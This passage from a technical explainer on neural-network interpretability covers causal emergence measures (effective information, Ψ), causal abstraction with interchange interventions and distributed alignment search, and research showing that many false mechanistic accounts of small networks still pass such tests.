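Rosas also applies the result to Hopfield networks, an older kind of neural network that stores patterns and retrieves one of them when started from a partial or corrupted version. Each neuron is either 1 or −1. The overlap between the current state and a stored pattern is the average, over all neurons, of the neuron's value times its value in the pattern. With the usual weights, the input to each neuron depends on the current state only through these overlaps, apart from a small correction because no neuron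 connects to itself. The overlaps are therefore a nearly closed level, and they can be used to describe which pattern the network retrieves without tracking individual neurons.

In a numerical test, Rosas stored 24 patterns, the letters G, J and R in all their rotations and reflections, in networks of 20 × 20 neurons. He derived coarser variables from the symmetries of a square, such as one that records the evidence for each letter regardless of its orientation. These variables predicted their own values 250 steps later substantially better than random coarse-grainings with the same number of values did.

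The symmetries in this test exist because Rosas chose symmetrical patterns. A language model with fixed weights is unlikely to have many exact symmetries. For instance, swapping the activations of two MLP neurons generally changes the activations in later layers unless they have the same outgoing weights. Approximate symmetries might be more common, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Effective information

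The microstate is always closed, so closure gives no reason to prefer a coarser level. In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and two co-authors proposed a measure that does give such a reason. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) explains the measure and revises the theory around it.

Effective information measures how much a system's state tells about its next state when someone sets the current state at random by intervention, with every state equally likely. It is the uncertainty about the next state before anyone knows the current one, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards:

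EI = H(next state) − H(next state | current state)

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty in bits. A system scores well if each state leads reliably to one next state (high determinism) and different states lead to different ones (low degeneracy).

Averaged over the four microstates, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so the first term is 2 bits. From state 4, the next state is certain, so the uncertainty is 0 bits. From each of the other three, three next states are equally likely, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty over the four starting states is 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

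For the grouping {1,2,3} and {4}, an intervention picks each group with probability 1/2. Each group is then equally likely to come next, and the current group fully determines which one does, so the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls this kind of increase causal emergence. The grouping {1,2} and {3,4}, which failed to be closed, also does poorly on this measure, with only 0.08 bits.

Hoel compares the increase to error correction in a communication channel. From state 1 the system moves unpredictably among three microstates, but it stays in the same group. He also argues that a thermostat's reading of 20°C required the room's temperature but not the exact arrangement of its particles.

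### The choice of interventions

The comparison between 0.81 and 1 uses two different sets of interventions. Setting each microstate with probability 1/4 puts the system in the group {1,2,3} with probability 3/4, while setting each of the groups {1,2,3} and {4} with probability 1/2 puts it there only half the time. A fair comparison uses the same interventions at both levels, with the probability for {1,2,3} spread evenly over its members.

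| Interventions | Information at the micro level | Information at the macro level |
|---|---|---|
| Each microstate with probability 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Each group with probability 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two levels have equal values in each row. The apparent gain comes from comparing the micro value in the first row with the macro value in the second. In general, a variable computed from the microstate can never carry more information about the future than the microstate does.

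As *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) acknowledges, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related criticism, that the mutual information is no higher at the macro level if states are given the probabilities with which they actually occur. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, collects other objections. The philosopher Dewhurst argues that the theory concerns explanation and doesn't show that the macro level has new causal powers. There is no empirical reason to prefer a uniform distribution. Some coarse-grainings give ambiguous results, so maximising effective information needs further constraints. The calculation also requires both the microscopic dynamics and the grouping, and researchers seldom know both.

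*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, one of several replies from defenders of the theory, compares many measures and several ways of choosing interventions. Only one combination, overall effective information under observed probabilities, showed no causal emergence, and even there some individual transitions were more informative at the macro level. This is good evidence that macro-variables often have cleaner relations than microstates, but it doesn't support the claim that they carry more information. In the four-state system, the individual transitions show no gain either once the interventions match.

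*When the map is better than the territory* (2016) addresses the worry that the experimenter creates the gain by choosing the interventions. It argues that nature may also act on a system in regular ways, and that some of those regularities may correspond to a macro-level model. That would justify a particular distribution in a particular case, such as when the environment sets the system to each group half the time, but then the microstates would carry the full bit too.

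Hoel's defence in 2025 is that observed frequencies are the wrong basis for causal claims. If a component always stays at 1 and nobody ever sets it to 0, observation can't show that it had to be at 1 to stay there. Finding out requires treating both values as possible. This is a good argument for intervening, but setting the groups with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 is also an intervention, so the argument doesn't explain why the groups should get equal weight.

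*A Law of Emergence* (2025) warns that a badly chosen probe "might reveal more about the probe itself than the system". As a standard, it proposes setting the macro-variable as desired while leaving the microstates as random as possible. Setting the group {1,2,3} would then mean picking each of its three members with probability 1/3. This rule specifies how to carry out a macro-level intervention but not how often to choose each group, and the disputed numbers depend on that frequency.

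### Causal emergence across many scales

Hoel's revised theory changes the score and drops the search for a single best level. The new score is determinism plus specificity minus one, where specificity is one minus degeneracy. This equals the effective information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states at that level. In the four-state system, the microstates score 0.81/2 ≈ 0.41, and the grouping into {1,2,3} and {4} scores 1.

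Under the matched weights of 3/4 and 1/4, this grouping still scores 0.81, about twice the micro value, so the new score is less vulnerable than the old one to the criticism about interventions. However, the information is the same at both levels, and the rest of the gain comes from dividing it by 1 bit at the macro level and 2 bits at the micro level. The macro level scores higher here because it leaves out unpredictable distinctions. Not every coarse level has this advantage, since grouping the states into {1,2} and {3,4} scores only 0.08. Leaving out these distinctions makes a description better, but it doesn't add causal information that the microstates lack.

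In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the calculation to every possible grouping. They define a level's gain as the amount by which its score exceeds the best score of any finer level beneath it, and keep the levels with a positive gain. In the four-state system, each of the three groupings that merge two of the states 1, 2 and 3 gains 0.17, and the grouping into {1,2,3} and {4} then gains another 0.42. In one of their own examples, a six-state system with a micro score of 0.63, grouping the states into three suitable pairs raises the score to 0.84, while another grouping into three lowers it to 0.13. In a five-state system with one source, a cycle of two states and two sinks, the largest contribution comes, as expected, from the grouping that separates source, cycle and sinks.

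Hoel claims in *I figured out how to engineer emergence*, a popular account of the work in The Intrinsic Perspective, that the new version negates older criticisms. It does address the complaint that the first version found only one level. But Jansma and Hoel still use a uniform distribution at each scale and assume that all transition probabilities are known in advance. For larger systems, they also search only a sample of the possible groupings, because even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways.

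### What counts as time in a network

All these criteria compare a state with a later state. Applying them to a transformer therefore requires deciding what counts as time, and that choice changes what the result would mean.

One option is to treat each layer as a time step. The microstate is then the activations at one layer across all positions, which fully determine the activations at the next layer and so the value of any macro-variable there. A macro-variable is therefore closed only if its value at one layer determines its value at the next for every input under study. Each layer has its own weights, so the rule linking these values may change from layer to layer, whereas Rosas and colleagues assume that the statistics stay the same over time.

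Tokens are a more natural time step for a persona, which is supposed to last through a conversation. The program picks tokens at random, so the transitions have real probabilities. The microstate has to include all the text so far, or the model's stored activations for it, so it grows with every token. The user's messages also come from outside the model, and a persona variable couldn't predict its own future if the user might next ask the model to play a villain. A fair test would therefore give the same messages to the predictor that uses the persona and the one that uses the microstate.

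If time is measured in training steps, the microstate is the full set of weights, and a macro-variable is closed if its future values during training can be predicted from its own earlier values. Finding such a variable would be a result about learning, but it wouldn't show that the finished network has a higher level at which it processes a prompt.

### Estimating the information

A table of transitions between microstates would have 1,024 × 1,024 entries, or about a million, for the ten detectors of the complaint network. No such table exists for a residual stream of 10,000 real numbers. If a real-valued microstate determines a continuous macro-variable exactly, their mutual information is infinite, so researchers have to round the numbers or add noise, and the result depends on the amount of rounding or noise. Effective information also uses a uniform distribution over activations, which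 requires a range for each one, and most combinations of activations drawn this way would never arise from any text.

In practice, researchers estimate information from samples. They may assume that the variables are Ga​ussian, or train a predictor and use its success as a lower bound on the information. If a predictor trained on all the activations forecasts a macro-variable better than the best predictor anyone can build from the macro-variable's own past, that is evidence against closure. If it does no better, the macro-variable may be closed, or the predictor may have failed to use relevant information in the activations. Rosas and colleagues warn that their theory is not straightforward to apply to data from large systems.

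Mutual information is an average, so it can hide a narrow failure such as the complaint network's trapdoor. If all microstates are equally likely, knowing the microstate as well as N, the number of active detectors, adds only 0.009 bits of information about the flag. This is under 1 per cent of the flag's total uncertainty of 0.96 bits. Few people would reject N over so little missing information, even though it includes the entire effect of the trapdoor.

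### A measurement on a trained network

Some estimators avoid the full microstate by comparing a macro-variable with the individual parts of the system. The best known is Ψ, which Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, set out to improve:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ now; V next)

V is the macro-variable and Xᵢ is the state of part i. Suppose V records whether an odd number of units is on, and the units switch at random in a way that never changes V. Then V carries one bit of information about its own next value, no single unit carries any, and Ψ is 1. A positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence in the sense that the whole predicts something no part predicts alone. Closure is a different requirement because it compares V with all the parts together. Liu and Zhang point out that different criteria for emergence can rank the same system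 differently.

Ψ has a downward bias that grows with the size of the system. If each of 500 units carries the same one bit about V, the formula subtracts that bit 500 times and gives −499. A large network with a lot of shared information will therefore seem to have no emergence even if it has some. Sas and colleagues correct for this by adding the shared information back in stages. Here, the first stage adds back 499 bits and gives zero, which is correct because any single unit already predicts V. Fuller corrections are more accurate but take more computation.

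Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, measured a version of Ψ in a network as it trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The network has 500 recurrent units with fixed random connections, followed by a trained layer of 10 units, and learns to predict the next value of a sequence from a chaotic system. The macro-variable is a three-number summary of the trained layer's activity. The time steps in Ψ are positions in the sequence, not epochs. Rajpal and Goodman corrected for information shared by pairs of units but not for information shared by larger groups.

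Ψ fell until about epoch 10 and then rose for the rest of training; half of the rise had occurred by about epoch 40. In control runs, where the training targets were out of order or came from a different sequence, Ψ fell in the same way but didn't recover. Over all of training, Ψ gained about 115 nats more with the true targets than in the controls (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The recovery therefore depends on the network learning how the sequence unfolds in time.

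Rajpal and Goodman also trained networks with different settings for the fixed part, such as how strongly it responds to the input, and measured how independent the learned representation became of those settings. On a scale where 1 means the representation carries no detectable trace of the settings, the score rose from 0.78 to 0.96, and half of that rise had occurred by about epoch 8. The score reached about 0.85 in the controls, so part of this independence arises without learning the task.

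Ψ was negative throughout, so the measurement doesn't establish that the representation is emergent even by this criterion. Rajpal and Goodman expect negative values with 500 units and interpret only changes in Ψ. A three-number summary can hardly carry 115 nats about its own next value, so most of the difference from the controls must come from the terms for the individual units. The remaining double counting also occurs in those terms. The trained layer may well have come to depend less on any single unit. Testing whether its summary is closed would require comparing the summary's predictions with those from all 500 units together.

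## Causal abstraction as the link between levels and mechanisms

Causal abstraction compares two models of a network, one describing it in full and the other at the proposed higher level, whereas closure and effective information compare a system's state with its own later state. The higher-level model is correct if matching interventions on the two models have matching results. Researchers can run this comparison on trained language models, and it also shows how a higher level relates to the circuits beneath it.

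### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable's mechanism is a rule that determines its value from the values of its direct causes. The standard version, which *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) uses, also gives each variable random noise. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the noise because a single pass through a network with fixed weights involves none. In this version, the variables are the network's activations, and each activation's mechanism is the arithmetic that computes it from earlier ones.

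To intervene on a variable, a researcher replaces its mechanism with a constant and lets the other mechanisms run as before. Suppose a network adds three whole numbers, a, b and c, and researchers think it starts by adding a and b. Their high-level model has the three inputs, an intermediate variable S and an output T:

S = a + b

T = S + c

Setting S to 9 makes it independent of a and b, so T becomes 9 + c whatever their values. In a rival model, the network first computes R = b + c and then T = a + R. The two models give the same answer for every input, so we can't choose between them using ordinary inputs and outputs. They differ only when someone intervenes on the intermediate value.

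### The consistency condition

Comparing a high-level model H with a low-level model L requires two maps. The abstraction map, τ, turns a state of the network into values of the high-level variables. A second map, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on H. The two models are consistent if, for every low-level intervention i that ω covers,

τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i)

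The left side is the result of intervening on the network, running it and translating the outcome into the high-level model's variables. The right side is the result of making the corresponding intervention on the high-level model and running it.

Rubenstein and colleagues published this condition in 2017 under the name "exact transformation". Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, retell an example that goes back to Rubenstein and colleagues, in which 99 people vote on a petition. The high-level model divides them into three groups of 33 and records only how many in each group vote yes and whether the petition passes, which takes at least 50 yes votes. There are more than 570 million ways to make exactly 20 people in the first group vote yes, and the condition requires all of them to have the same high-level result. They do, because only the total matters. If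 one voter's ballot counted twice, the outcome could depend on whether that voter was among the 20, and the group count would no longer be a good variable.

Under the 2017 condition, researchers choose which interventions to include, and a high-level variable need not correspond to a particular part of the system. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern proposed a stricter relation, constructive abstraction. Each high-level variable gets its own set of low-level variables, the sets don't overlap, and a separate map turns the values in each set into a value of the high-level variable. The condition must then hold for every intervention on the high-level variables. A low-level variable outside all the sets is an unmapped variable.

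Geiger and colleagues show that every such mapping consists of three operations: dropping the unmapped variables, merging each set of variables into one, and merging values of the resulting variable. For the complaint network, merging the ten detectors gives one variable with 1,024 values, and merging the values with equal totals gives N, the number of active detectors. The last operation raises the question of how specifically to describe a cause, which philosophers have discussed using the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

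N is a constructive abstraction of the complaint network only if there is no trapdoor, because a single exception violates the condition. Few descriptions of trained networks will be perfect, so researchers also use approximate abstraction. They choose a measure of how well the two results agree, a probability for each intervention, and a way to combine the scores. With the trapdoor, N gives the right answer for 99.9 per cent of microstates on average. In 2019, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed taking the largest disagreement instead of an average, and by that measure N fails. Geiger and colleagues leave the choice to the user.

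### An interchange intervention step by step

To set S directly in the network, researchers would have to know which activations represent which value. An interchange intervention avoids this by taking the activations from a run on another input. In the adding network, let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input be (4, 5, 7). Suppose researchers believe that a certain group of neurons, called the site, holds a + b.

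1. They run the network on the source input and record the activations at the site.
2. They run it on the base input, overwrite the site with the recorded activations, and let the later layers compute the output.
3. They make the same swap in the high-level model. On the source input S is 4 + 5 = 9, and with c = 3 from the base input the output is 12.
4. They check whether the network's output is also 12.

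The network would answer 6 on the base input and 16 on the source input without the swap. After the swap, its answer depends on what the site holds.

| What the site holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| a + c | 2 + 11 = 13 |
| The full sum | 16 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 |

An output of 13 would refute the hypothesis without showing which of two alternatives is right. A source input of (4, 6, 9) would distinguish them, because the output would be 16 if the site holds b + c and 15 if it holds a + c.

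An output of 12 also does not show where in the network the addition happens. A site that held 4 and 5 as two separate numbers, still to be added, would give 12 as well. This is compatible with the high-level model, because the abstraction map can do the addition. Researchers can try to replace a alone at the site. If they can get an output of 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 this way, the site still holds a separately from b.

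### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers repeat such trials with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the network and the high-level model give the same output. If the base and source inputs are always identical, it reduces to ordinary accuracy.

A false hypothesis will still get some predictions right by chance. If all the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, a site that holds b + c will give the output predicted for a + b in 6.7 per cent of trials. With only two possible outputs, chance matches are far more common. Some researchers therefore use a finer measure. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, a 2026 paper on how models handle grammar in several languages, measures how much a swap raises the probability of the source's answer relative to how much it lowers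 the probability of the base's.

Researchers can run every possible interchange trial only on small systems. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that takes two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both or in neither. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 swaps for one intermediate variable and 531,441 for two at once. They used a program to check that the consistency condition holds for every one. For a language model, researchers can only test a sample of swaps, and even 1,000 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

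The score also covers less than the full condition. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the score uses only the high-level model's output, not its internal variables or mechanisms. The unmapped variables before and beside the site keep their values from the base input, so the score doesn't directly test whether changing them would matter. Lorenz and Tull treat agreement under interchange interventions as a weaker relation than constructive abstraction, because it covers only activations that some input produces. That restriction has an advantage, since a network's response to activations that never arise may have little to do with how it normally works.

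### Distributed alignment search

So far the site has been a known group of neurons. After training a network on the task with pairs of shapes, researchers found no group of neurons that encoded whether the first pair matched. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that rotating the activation space of one layer was enough to reveal the variable, which lay along a direction that spanned many neurons.

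The adding network can illustrate this with two neurons. Suppose the first holds 0.8S + 0.6c and the second holds −0.6S + 0.8c, where S = a + b. The output unit computes 1.4 times the first plus 0.2 times the second, which equals S + c. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives activations of (4.2, 0.6), and the source input (4, 5, 7) gives (11.4, 0.2). Swapping in the first neuron's source value produces an output of 16.08, and swapping in the second's produces 5.92. Neither is near 12, the sum of the source's S and the base's c, so someone who tested only single neurons would wrongly conclude that the network has no variable for a + b.

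Projecting the activations onto the direction (0.8, −0.6) gives the value of S, which is 0.8 × 4.2 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 3 on the base input and 9 on the source input. Adding the difference of 6 along that direction changes the base activations to (9, −3) and the output to 1.4 × 9 − 0.2 × 3 = 12.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds such directions automatically. For base activations h and source activations h′, the swap is

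h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

where the columns of R are k directions at right angles to one another. Everything at right angles to them keeps its base value. For each training pair, the high-level model supplies the output that the swap should produce, and gradient descent adjusts R until the network's output matches as often as possible. The network's own weights don't change. Researchers choose k in advance, or use a later variant that learns it, and then measure accuracy on new pairs.

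This is a search for the site that best fits a hypothesis, so a good score is less surprising than it would be for a site chosen beforehand. The choice of which maps to allow matters a great deal, since Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that with no restriction almost any network matches almost any algorithm that solves its task. Most researchers allow only maps that, like R, are linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that small recurrent networks can store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, but that as of August 2025 nobody had found a causal variable stored that way in a pretrained large language model.

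### Circuits are abstractions too

A circuit is also a simplified description of a network, so researchers have to check it against the network. They usually do this by replacing the signals on all the connections outside the circuit with fixed values, such as averages. Geiger and colleagues use a causal model to express the claim that the circuit is enough for its task. The model has three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that is on when those signals are replaced. The circuit is correct if turning the switch on doesn't change the network's behaviour on the task.

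This model contains no variable for what any part of the circuit represents. A statement such as "this head passes on the identity of the previous token" does say what a part represents, and researchers need to intervene on that head to test it. Circuits and workspaces therefore both leave things out and can be wrong about what they leave out, though a circuit usually leaves out less.

Several abstractions of the same network can be correct at once. A high-level model of the adding network could keep the exact values of S and T, only their last digits, or only whether they are odd or even. Each of these three models is coarser than the one before, since a number's last digit determines whether it is odd or even. A fourth model, which keeps only the remainders after division by 3, is coarser than the first but neither coarser nor finer than the other two. All four correctly predict the result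 of the swap that produced 12, each at its own level of detail. Evidence for a circuit is therefore not evidence against a higher-level description, and two higher-level descriptions conflict only if they predict different results for the same intervention.

Exact abstractions can always be stacked. If a program is an abstraction of assembly code and the assembly code is an abstraction of the hardware, then the program is an abstraction of the hardware, and its abstraction map is the two maps applied in turn. When the abstractions are approximate, their errors can add up. If each of two steps fails on 5 per cent of trials, the combined description may fail on 10 per cent.

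Researchers can reach a higher level by stacking, but they can also map activations to it directly. To do so, they need to know which activations represent each high-level variable and how to translate their values, but not how earlier layers computed those values. In the adding network, someone who has found the direction for S can run every trial without knowing which weights do the addition. A finished circuit diagram would still make it easier to guess the map and to predict when it will fail.

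### A general theory of abstraction

By 2026, researchers had many related definitions of abstraction and no agreement on when to use each. Lorenz and Tull bring them together with category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. They treat an intervention as one kind of query, meaning a calculation run on a model. Exact transformation, constructive abstraction, interchange interventions and distributed variables are all cases of one equation, in which running a query on the low-level model and translating the result to the high level gives the same answer as translating first and then running the high-level query. They also prove that for abstractions of this general kind, an abstraction of an abstraction is itself an abstraction of the original model.

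The theory distinguishes two ways of matching queries between levels. The first maps each high-level query to a single low-level query, so "set S" maps to "set the site". The second maps specific low-level interventions to high-level ones, often many to one, as with the 570 million ways to get 20 votes. Most earlier definitions take the second form, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the first is more basic because it depends on how the two models are built, not on particular values.

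Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger relation, mechanism-level abstraction. Constructive abstraction requires the two models to agree as wholes under every high-level intervention. Mechanism-level abstraction also requires each high-level mechanism to match a corresponding piece of the network. In the adding network, one piece would have to turn a and b into the value at the site, and another would have to turn that value and c into the output, each in agreement with its high-level equation. A high-level model that met this condition would roughly divide the network into working parts, which is much of what circuit researchers look for. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions satisfy it.

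### Months and sums in Llama

Wu and colleagues showed in 2023 that distributed alignment search also works on large language models, according to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026). A detailed recent example is *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and hours. The model represents months in a circle, so a natural guess is that it moves six steps around that circle.

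Feucht and colleagues searched the residual stream at the last token of the question. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could replace the starting month, weekday or hour alone, or the number of steps alone, with more than 95 per cent accuracy. For example, taking the number of steps from one question and the starting month from another gave the correct month for that combination. Just after that MLP, accuracy for replacing the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while accuracy for replacing the answer reached 100 per cent. This is what we would expect if the MLP combines the two inputs, because they can't be changed separately after they are added.

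These results fit both a model that computes months directly and one that first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. To tell the two apart, Feucht and colleagues moved activations from month questions into ordinary sums such as "a + b =". The network then gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of trials, if answers too large by exactly 100 count as correct, and it never answered with a month. It also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. Activations moved from sums into questions about months, weekdays or hours produced the matching answer in at least 40 per cent of trials. For months, the rate was about the same as the network's accuracy without intervention.

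So the descriptions in terms of months and sums both hold, the first at a higher level than the second, though the evidence for the sums is less clean. At a lower level than both, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the MLP in layer 18, that carry out the addition for all the tasks. These neurons form clusters, each of which tracks the sum with a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. The high-level experiments had located the addition before anyone identified these neurons.

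### What a score below 100 per cent supports

A score of 78 per cent could mean that the hypothesis is right for most inputs and wrong for the rest, or that the site holds a different variable that often agrees with the proposed one. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, distinguish these cases by recording which pairs of inputs pass the swap in both directions, then grouping inputs that pass with one another.

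In their first case, they trained GPT-2 small to evaluate a formula of the form "(p and q) or r" until it was right 99.7 per cent of the time. Distributed alignment search found a site in layer 7 that seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of about 78 per cent. When they sorted the inputs, one group contained those where "p and q" was false, so the answer was r. The site held only r. If p, q and r are independent and each true half the time, a site with no effect should score 53 per cent when tested for the final answer, and a site holding only r should score 81 per cent. The hypothesis that the site held the final answer could therefore score near 80 per cent even though it was wrong.

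Li and colleagues then added a variable for "p and q" and found another site, where the accuracy was nearly perfect. By repeating the procedure, they recovered the whole formula and showed that the network doesn't use the logically equivalent "(p or r) and (q or r)".

Li and colleagues tested an existing hypothesis about how Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google, answers questions such as "who filled a cup?" after reading ten similar statements. The hypothesis is that the model tracks the relevant statement's position in the list. Only 24 per cent of input pairs passed in both directions. The successes were concentrated among questions about the first three statements and the last one, and accuracy rose to 90 per cent when the claim was restricted to those. The hypothesis therefore correctly describes part of what the model does, although this was not apparent from the low overall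 figure.

The third case was less successful. Li and colleagues looked in Llama-3.1-8B for a variable that holds the language spoken in a city, separately from the city's country, continent and time zone. Accuracy on new inputs was 14.3 per cent. It was about 98 per cent for swaps between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking ones, but those swaps shouldn't change the answer, so this is weak evidence for a language variable.

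An intermediate score therefore supports a claim only about the inputs and swaps that researchers tried, and only to the extent that it beats what plausible rival hypotheses would score on the same trials. A score of 78 per cent doesn't mean that the description is 78 per cent true, and it doesn't show whether the failures are scattered or all fall in one kind of prompt.

Even a perfect score applies only to the inputs tested. Geiger, Harding and Icard compare this to testing a child who can say whether two pairs of pictures are alike. If she does this by judging whether the pictures in each pair are the same and then comparing the two answers, she should also succeed with arrows, which she has never seen in the task. If she fails, the first test didn't measure the general ability. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that causal variables located with linear maps help predict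 how a language model will behave on unfamiliar versions of a task. One task is to say whether a price lies between two limits, and an unfamiliar version might use Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

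## Why many false descriptions pass

A high-level model may predict the result of every swap that researchers try. This shows that the network works as the model describes only if a wrong model would have failed some of those swaps. Two papers from 2025 show that wrong models often pass, one with a mathematical proof and the other by counting the accounts that fit some very small networks.

### How a powerful map can align anything

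Distributed alignment search rotates a layer's activations before a swap and rotates them back afterwards. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if researchers may use any invertible function as the map instead of a rotation. They proved that, with no limit on this function, every algorithm for a task passes as a description of every network that solves the task. All interchange interventions then have exactly the results that the algorithm predicts. The proof makes five assumptions:

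1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could list them one after another. Texts and digital images both qualify.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, and for every possible output, some setting of the activations makes the network give that output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
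5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, if the weights and activations are exact real numbers. The third can fail in theory for a model with a large vocabulary, but seems to hold in practice.

The network that adds a, b and c illustrates the proof. It computes a + b first and stores the result across two neurons. Suppose the same layer has a third neuron that holds a and has no effect on the output, so that the three activations together identify the input. The false model to be aligned with this network computes R = b + c first and then a + R.

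1. Give every input its own code number, and define the map so that each transformed coordinate holds the code of the whole input.
2. Take the coordinate assigned to R from the source input (4, 5, 7), and leave the others as they are on the base input (1, 2, 3). The result is a mixture of two codes that no ordinary input produces.
3. Choose which activations this mixture should turn back into. Since it never occurs in normal use, the choice is free. The codes reveal both inputs, and the false model predicts 1 + (5 + 7) = 13, so pick unused activations that make the network answer 13. Values of 9 and 2 in the first two neurons will do, because 1.4 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 13.

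After someone has done this for every pair of inputs, the false model has a perfect score. Whoever built the map computed b + c, which the network never does. The network only had to be able to output 13. Unused activations never run out, because countably many inputs use only countably many real numbers. Without the third neuron, (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) would produce the same activations, so no map could recover a and the construction would fail.

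Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but if they allow every map, they can confirm any algorithm. They have no principle for choosing how complex a map to allow between these extremes.

### Untrained networks that pass

The proof assumes a map built with perfect knowledge of the network, but researchers have to learn a map from examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested this case by training small reversible neural networks as their non-linear maps.

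Their main test used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other person's name. With non-linear maps, this algorithm reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on models of every size while their weights were still random. Only the two largest sizes learn the task. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn it around training step 3,000, yet the strongest map scored almost perfectly throughout training.

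An untrained model doesn't satisfy the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover this result. The result probably occurs because the score counts only trials with a swap. Nearly all swaps produce activations that never occur naturally, and the map can supply the right answer for those even if the model can't do the task.

Linear maps worked better. They came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability. But they sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can itself learn part of the task.

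On a smaller network, which judges whether two pairs of items are alike, the most complex maps scored over 80 per cent before the network had any training. But one candidate algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in a single step, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for it. Searches in practice therefore find less than the theorem allows, but a high score is still not reliable evidence that a description is true.

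### Thousands of accounts of one small network

False descriptions can pass even without an unlimited map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) matched variables directly to neurons in networks so small that they could check every possibility. The networks computed logic functions such as exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

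Researchers used two strategies to explain how a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computes XOR. In the first, they started from circuits. They ran every subnetwork with the rest of the network removed and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate that fits its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. In the second, they started from two logical formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values, requiring perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each formula.

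As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm strategy. No network had only one circuit with only one reading. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of accounts, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

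Méloux and colleagues give a full list of readings for one circuit, and two of them show how such accounts can differ. The two readings are the same for both hidden layers. The second hidden layer has a neuron P, which is off when exactly one input is on, and a neuron Q, which is off when both inputs are on. In one reading the output is "not P", and in the other it is "Q and not P".

| Inputs that are on | P | Q | "Not P" | "Q and not P" |
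|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No input does this | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The readings agree on every input, because no input turns P and Q off together. But they predict different outputs if a researcher takes P from a run with one input on and Q from a run with both on. The criterion for circuits didn't include this swap, so both readings passed.

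Some of the accounts do not conflict. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas on the same network, and four passed. In one of the four, the output is on when "at least one" and "not both" are true, and in another, it is off when "both" or "neither" is true. The two formulas use the same neurons and differ only in whether a high activation counts as 1 or 0, so they predict the same result for every swap. The totals for the algorithm strategy are therefore higher than the number of conflicting explanations.

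### Random networks and scrambled data

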